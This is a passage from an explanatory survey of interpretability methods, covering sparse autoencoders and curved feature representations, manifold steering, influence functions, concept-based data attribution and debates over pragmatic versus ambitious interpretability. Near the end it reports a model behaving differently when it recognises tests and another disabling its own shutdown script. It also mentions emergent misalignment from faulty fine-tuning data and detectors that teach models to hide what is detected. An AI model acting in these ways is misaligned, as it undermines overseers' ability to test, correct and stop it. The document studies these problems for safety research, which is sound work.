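Suppose a feature moves evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions, of which only the nearest is active. A point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction leaves $\sin^2\varphi$ of its squared length unexplained. The average over the circle is

$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

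This is about 5 per cent with 8 directions and about 1.3 per cent with 16. The reconstruction looks good by the usual measure, but no single entry reveals the circle. If the circle represents the date, each of the 8 entries is active for about six and a half weeks of the year. One might get the label "late winter" and another "start of the school year", and the labels would not show that the entries belong together or in what order.

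Three dictionary entries pointing 120 degrees apart could reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but most points would need two of them to be active. Sparse training penalises activating the second entry, so it can favour many narrow entries over a few that span the plane.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how each one represented weekdays, years, colours, temperatures and similar properties. In the ideal case, which they call capture, one small group of dictionary entries spans the whole curve and is active for every value. On average, though, the dictionaries needed far more entries than the curve's subspace has dimensions. Most of the entries covered overlapping stretches of the curve, and some were partly redundant. For years, some entries fired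 on a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade.

This may partly explain why dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree. Rotating all 8 directions in the example by 20 degrees changes every entry but leaves the average error the same. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that steering with a single entry often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve. Labels can miss what the entries do together. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, researchers at T-Tech looked for character counting in open models and found entries that each responded to a range of positions, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

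To find the curve again, an analyst has to regroup the entries. Clustering them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because entries for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this with methods based on when entries fire. One of the two best fits an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i b_is_i\Big)$$

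Here $s_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $b_i$ accounts for how often the entry fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two entries fire together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they fire together less often. Either sign can indicate a shared curve. In the circle example, the 8 entries never fire together, so their couplings would be strongly negative.

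The comparison of grouping methods used only three properties with three entries each. The Ising method also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Fitting a curve and moving along it

An analyst who already has a property in mind can look for its shape directly:

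1. Run prompts that vary the property and little else, and average the activations for each value.
2. Plot the averages along their main principal components, and look at all the dictionary entries that respond to the property together.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the averages.
4. Move an activation along the curve from one value to another, then along a straight line between the same two values, and compare the model's outputs at each step.

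Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The straight path between the two values' average activations, $h_0$ and $h_1$, is $(1-t)h_0+t\,h_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The curved path is $s\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big)$, where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the two values' positions on the fitted curve and $s$ converts a position into an activation.

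For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Thursday is at 154. The midpoint of the curve from Monday to Thursday is at 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday, and still at distance 1 from the centre. The midpoint of the straight line is at the same angle but only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activations lie. If later layers depend on that distance as well as the angle, the model could produce an output it would never normally produce.

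In the experiment, steering along the curve moved probability steadily from one day to the next. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the expected answers.

The team also measured how well distances between activations matched distances between the corresponding output probabilities, following the curve through each:

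| Property | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

### Testing the space between the values

A spline passes smoothly through any set of points, so fitting one doesn't show that the positions between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for weekdays in the same model. Steering near the output, at layer 28, changed the answers smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. With steering at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next one.

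Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

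Steering up to halfway towards the next day changed the time of day the model predicted for an event by about a minute. Steering equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to one day's angle and moved towards the centre, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. Averages can hide these gaps. If half the activations are near Monday and half near Tuesday, their average falls between the two, where there may be no activations. An analyst should therefore plot individual activations as well as averages.

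The best reading of these results is that the weekday circle is seven separate states in calendar order. Other properties may be represented differently, because a weekday has only seven possible values. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested properties that vary continuously, such as colour. They found that the weekday words in the output account for much, but not all, of the step pattern.

The type of curve also matters, because one that fits the activations well can still be the wrong description of what the model needs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to one model's character counts, with an $R^2$ of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Training the model to match the helix raised the $R^2$ for the shorter range to 0.93. However, the retrained model misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6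 after ordinary training on the task.

### A circle doesn't show how the model computes

Nanda and colleagues found that their small network does modular addition by rotating around a circle. Llama 3.1 8B has circles for weekdays and months, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it uses ordinary addition instead of rotation to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 to 8 (August) to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

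The starting month and the number of months combine at layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear at that token position until layers 22 to 25. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a months prompt tended to make the model answer February. Copying in the other direction usually made the model answer an addition prompt with the sum, either as 14 or, oddly, as 114. When the model had answered the months prompt wrongly, this second kind of copying still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of trials, so the model often added correctly and failed only at converting the sum to a month.

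The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same 28 neurons perform it for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. An analyst who plotted only the months would see a circle with a period of 12 and guess the wrong algorithm. The earlier interventions on weekday circles are still valid evidence of where a model reads the starting day, but they don't show how it does the addition.

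Word statistics in text can produce a circle without any neural network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus. Principal component analysis of the names of the twelve months gave a circle in calendar order, because months close together in the year tend to appear together in text.

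They then trained small autoencoders to compress these lists of words. Overlap between directions only caused errors in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, but it can help when features are correlated. If the direction for "December" points partly towards the direction for "Christmas", the presence of "December" helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas", which often appears with it.

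In a test with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, an autoencoder with fewer than 6 dimensions placed them in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it paired features in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In the word experiments, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favoured arrangements that exploit correlations. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect efficient storage of correlated words, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses it for anything else.

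### When linear tools are good enough

A short piece of a curve is nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, a 10-degree arc departs from the straight line between its ends by at most 0.004, compared with 0.29 for a 90-degree arc. A steering vector can therefore work for small changes and fail for large ones.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes a related defence of linear probes. Even if the days of the week form a circle, Monday is a single point that a linear classifier can separate from the other days. A linear probe is therefore enough to detect when a text mentions Monday.

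The counting study also began with linear features. Gurnee and colleagues noticed several dictionary entries that fired on overlapping ranges of character counts, which led them to the curve. Ten entries, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstructed the average activations for all 150 counts. The model's last step is also nearly linear. Late in the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The team adds that fitting curves takes researchers a lot of time and works best for properties they already know how to measure.

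Linear tools are therefore adequate for detecting a particular value or making a small change, but much less so for explaining how a model compares values or moves between distant ones. For example, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.985 did not reveal that Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates its character counts to compare them with the line width.

### Nonlinear maps can fit anything

Allowing nonlinear probes and maps creates the opposite problem. Feucht and colleagues tested their account of addition with causal abstraction. In this method, the analyst proposes an algorithm and uses an alignment map to specify which part of the activations holds each of its variables. The analyst then overwrites that part and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Feucht and colleagues used a linear map with at most 16 dimensions.

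Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so this test is worthless unless the map is limited. Roughly, suppose that under the proposed algorithm, changing some variable should change the answer from February to May. A flexible enough map can find an activation that makes the network answer May and treat it as the variable's new value, so the network passes the test regardless of what it was computing.

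Requiring a linear map prevents this, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the analyst wanted to find out whether it does. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against how well it fits.

An analyst can choose a simple family of maps, such as a circle in a plane, before seeing the results, and then test the fitted map on something it wasn't trained for. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on sums such as "8+5=" and then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. A map that had only memorised the sums probably wouldn't work on months. The steering succeeded only after they made the signal ten times stronger than normal, so the probes may have captured only part of what the model uses. An untrained network is a useful control here, as it is for crosscoders.

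## Choosing among the methods and combining them

Which method to use depends on the question, but an analyst can use it only with the access it requires. The table assumes that an analyst who has a model's weights can also run the model and save its activations.

| Question | Method | Access | Main cost | Cheapest good check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did fine-tuning change? | Singular vectors of the weight difference | Weights before and after | Running text to name the directions | Steer along a direction and watch the behaviour |
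| Which weights produce this output? | Parameter decomposition | Weights, sample text | Training the subcomponents | Switch parts of the rest back on |
| Which training examples caused this? | Influence functions | Weights, training data | One gradient per example | Retrain without the top group, then without a random one |
| When did this mechanism form? | Comparing checkpoints | Saved checkpoints | Repeating the analysis at each one | Take the same measurement at step 0 |
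| When did the structure change? | Local learning coefficient | Checkpoints, sample text | Sampling weights around each one | Inspect the sampled loss and compare with the Fisher trace |
| What does a dictionary miss? | Residual audit | Weights, dictionary | Running text with and without it | Put the reconstruction back and measure the loss |
| Does a property lie on a curve? | Curve fitting | Weights, prompts that vary the property | Designing the prompts | Plot single activations, then steer along the curve |

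Only the check on training examples requires retraining the model. This is often practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining, so claims about pretraining data usually rest on weaker evidence.

### What an outside auditor can't do

An outside auditor of a closed model can usually only send prompts and read the replies. None of the methods in the table works with that access, because they all need at least the weights. The auditor can still test behaviour and search public web pages for passages that match a reply, though a match doesn't show that the developer trained on that page.

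If the developer provides only the final weights, the auditor can decompose them, audit a feature dictionary and look for curved representations. Without the training data, the auditor can score documents they already suspect but can't discover others. They also need checkpoints to tell when a mechanism formed. If a habit appeared in fine-tuning, the best next request is for the base weights and the fine-tuning data, so that the auditor can compare the weights and run a retraining test.

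A developer could also run the analysis for the auditor, who should then choose the method, the query and the comparison group in advance.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

An influence function can estimate how training data affect any quantity that has a gradient, including quantities inside the model. If $f$ is that quantity, giving training example $z$ slightly more weight changes it at the rate

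$$-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta,z)$$

In the earlier example, the model is the average of 1, 2 and 6. If $f$ is the fitted value, the formula gives +3 for the data point 6, −2 for 1 and −1 for 2, because more weight on 6 raises the average and more weight on 1 or 2 lowers it.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) let $f$ measure how well a single attention head performs its function. They compute the gradients and the curvature only over that head's weights. They scored only the text used during the part of training when the heads form, because scoring the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute.

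They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through that period. They ignored the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, in one condition and repeated them in the other. Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random samples had no such effect.

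The high-scoring samples in Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment mainly affect how quickly induction heads form. Models in both conditions ended up with similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when training ignored 95 per cent of the samples in one period. Chen, Luo and Pan's claim that the high-scoring samples are necessary for the heads to develop is therefore too strong. In Wang and Murfet's patterning experiment, by contrast, giving repeated-phrase tokens no weight prevented almost all induction heads from forming.

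The high-scoring samples were full of repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless repeated characters. A language model described the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and wrote scripts to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models by about 10 to 16 per cent. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 with text generated from its own top samples.

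In-context learning improved and worsened along with the induction heads. This supports Olsson and colleagues' claim that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but repetitive text could also improve it in a way that doesn't involve the heads.

The method also misses indirect causes, such as data that affect an induction head only through the previous-token head it relies on. For two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the team inspected the top-ranked text but did not retrain the models, so the causal evidence covers only smaller models.

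### Tracing a concept to its training data

An analyst may want to explain a trait, such as flattering the user, that can appear in many different replies. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) is an early attempt that uses TRAK to find the training examples behind a probe's predictions about images. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the trait as a direction $v$ and uses the influence formula with $f = v^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation on a test prompt.

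This still takes a gradient for every training example. By leaving out the curvature and the details of how the weights would change, they derive two shortcuts:

- The projection difference measures how much further the training response lies along $v$ than the model's own reply to the same prompt.
- The vector filter measures only how far the training response lies along $v$.

If the training response and the model's own reply both score 5 on the trait, the vector filter gives 5, but the projection difference is 0 because the model already shows the trait to that degree. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference 142 seconds. Concept influence and ordinary influence functions each took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

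Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or mistakes in school mathematics. Researchers call the resulting bad behaviour on unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. The team ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the models.

Concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait. The shortcuts were competitive when the faulty examples resembled the test questions, but on the mathematics data the vector filter sometimes failed completely, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't look malicious.

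The vector filter, the fastest method, did best on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B on the whole dataset raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small, so this result is weaker than those from the deliberately faulty datasets.

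Rosser and Lee's probe likewise beat EK-FAC on risky financial advice, though filtering mostly failed on ordinary behaviours.

### From a description of activations to faulty data

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used an internal analysis to decide what to look for in the training data. The tool starts from two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. The researchers trained the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original, and the trained tools explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

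Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak clues that the user was a native speaker of that language. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote anything in it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced vodka with champagne.

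This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The team couldn't have traced the switching to its source from the descriptions alone. The strongest test of this explanation is to repair the faulty pairs, retrain, and see whether the switching stops.

The descriptions can contain false details. For example, given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. An analyst should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis to test. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

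The tool may still help an auditor who has the weights but not the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents without the tool, and could do so without seeing the training data.

### An untested combination

Parameter decomposition could make attribution more precise than scoring a whole head, because one head can take part in several mechanisms. If $G$ is the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to a weight matrix, then

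$$-u_c^\top G\, v_c$$

measures how strongly a gradient step on that example pushes the matrix along subcomponent $c$. An analyst could use this to rank training examples by their effect on, say, the query subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues found behind previous-token attention. This proposal appears to be untested.

Subcomponents can overlap, which is likely to be a problem. If two subcomponents of equal size have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an example that changes the matrix only along the first will score 90 per cent as high on the second as on the first. The subcomponents also describe a single checkpoint, so gradients from earlier in training may not match them.

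### An investigation from start to finish

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 customer-service conversations. Afterwards, the model often recommends a paid upgrade to people who didn't ask about one. The company has the base weights and the fine-tuning data, and can retrain the model.

1. Measure the habit in both models. On 500 prompts, the fine-tuned model recommends the upgrade 30 per cent of the time and the base model 1 per cent. If the rates were equal, fine-tuning would not be the cause, and the team could stop examining its data. The team should also check that the instructions given to the model don't mention upgrades.
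2. Search the data. A language model reads the conversations and finds 1,200 with unprompted recommendations. The team retrains without them, and again without 1,200 random conversations, using several seeds for each. If the rate falls to 2 per cent in the first case and stays near 30 in the second, the team has found the cause and can stop.
3. If that fails, rank the conversations by a concept direction. The team subtracts the average activation on replies without the recommendation from the average on replies with it. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues measured, the vector filter would score all 20,000 conversations in 19 minutes, and concept influence in about six and a half hours. If removing the top group weakens the habit much more than removing a random group, the search ends here.
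4. If the habit survives, fine-tune the base model on unrelated conversations. If the habit appears anyway, the model probably learned it earlier, and the team needs the original developer's checkpoints and corpus. Without them, the search for an origin ends, although the team can still try to train the habit away.
5. If the habit appears only in some conversations and nobody can see why, look at the singular vectors of the weight difference. The team looks for a direction that separates those conversations from the rest. Finding a phrase that reliably switches the habit on would answer this question.

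The team would use the other methods later, if at all. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning could show when the habit began and which batches of data to examine first. Parameter decomposition might allow a precise edit, but it hasn't yet worked well on a model this large. A residual audit would matter if the team wanted to claim that a list of features fully explains the habit. Curve fitting would help only if the habit depended on a quantity, such as the number of days until a subscription expires. The local learning coefficient would add little because the team can measure the habit directly.

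As Matlin and colleagues point out, a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right, so a team that stops at the second step may still be wrong about what caused the habit. The 1,200 conversations might also have had an unusually enthusiastic tone, and the tone might have caused the habit. This doesn't matter to a team that only wants to repair the model, but a team writing rules for future training data should also retrain on a version of the conversations that keeps the tone but drops the recommendation.

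### Whether simpler methods are enough

In this investigation, the simplest methods come first and may answer the question. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends this order in general. In late 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's priority is making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, so they choose a measurable task on a current model that tracks progress towards that goal. They start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complex methods only if these fail.

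The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. The team now considers that choice of measure a mistake, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for practical use. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it has learned facts about someone.

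Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

In the second example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers investigated a model's behavior without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

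Both cases suited simple methods because the researchers already knew which behaviour to study and could produce it at will. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of full understanding. It compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows much more of the program at once and can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. The essay also argues that AGI will probably differ from current models, so researchers need to know why a safety method works to predict when it will stop working.

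As evidence of progress, the essay compares a 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with recent circuits that perform similarly complex tasks using about six neurons and attention channels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the recent circuits come from models trained to be sparse. The essay also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

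Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether full understanding is possible. One argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that hidden structure elsewhere in the model could invalidate any partial explanation. Another argued that simple detectors have a limited future because using them to improve a model also rewards the model for hiding what they detect. A critic of the pragmatic position objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

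So far, the evidence supports trying simple methods first. This includes questions about training data, where a language model judge and the vector filter have each beaten influence functions. Matlin and colleagues accept a similar standard for using attribution to choose pretraining data. They say their case for it fails if attribution can't beat simpler selection methods at equal compute, counting the compute spent on attribution.

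Simple methods do badly when the analyst can't produce the behaviour, as with the backdoors that Zhong and Raghunathan detected from weight differences.

It's hard to judge whether understanding today's models will help with future ones. Induction heads turned out to matter in larger models as well as small ones. But Nanda and colleagues' small network adds numbers by rotation, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months that way. So even when researchers fully understand a mechanism in one model, it's only a hypothesis that the next model uses the same one.
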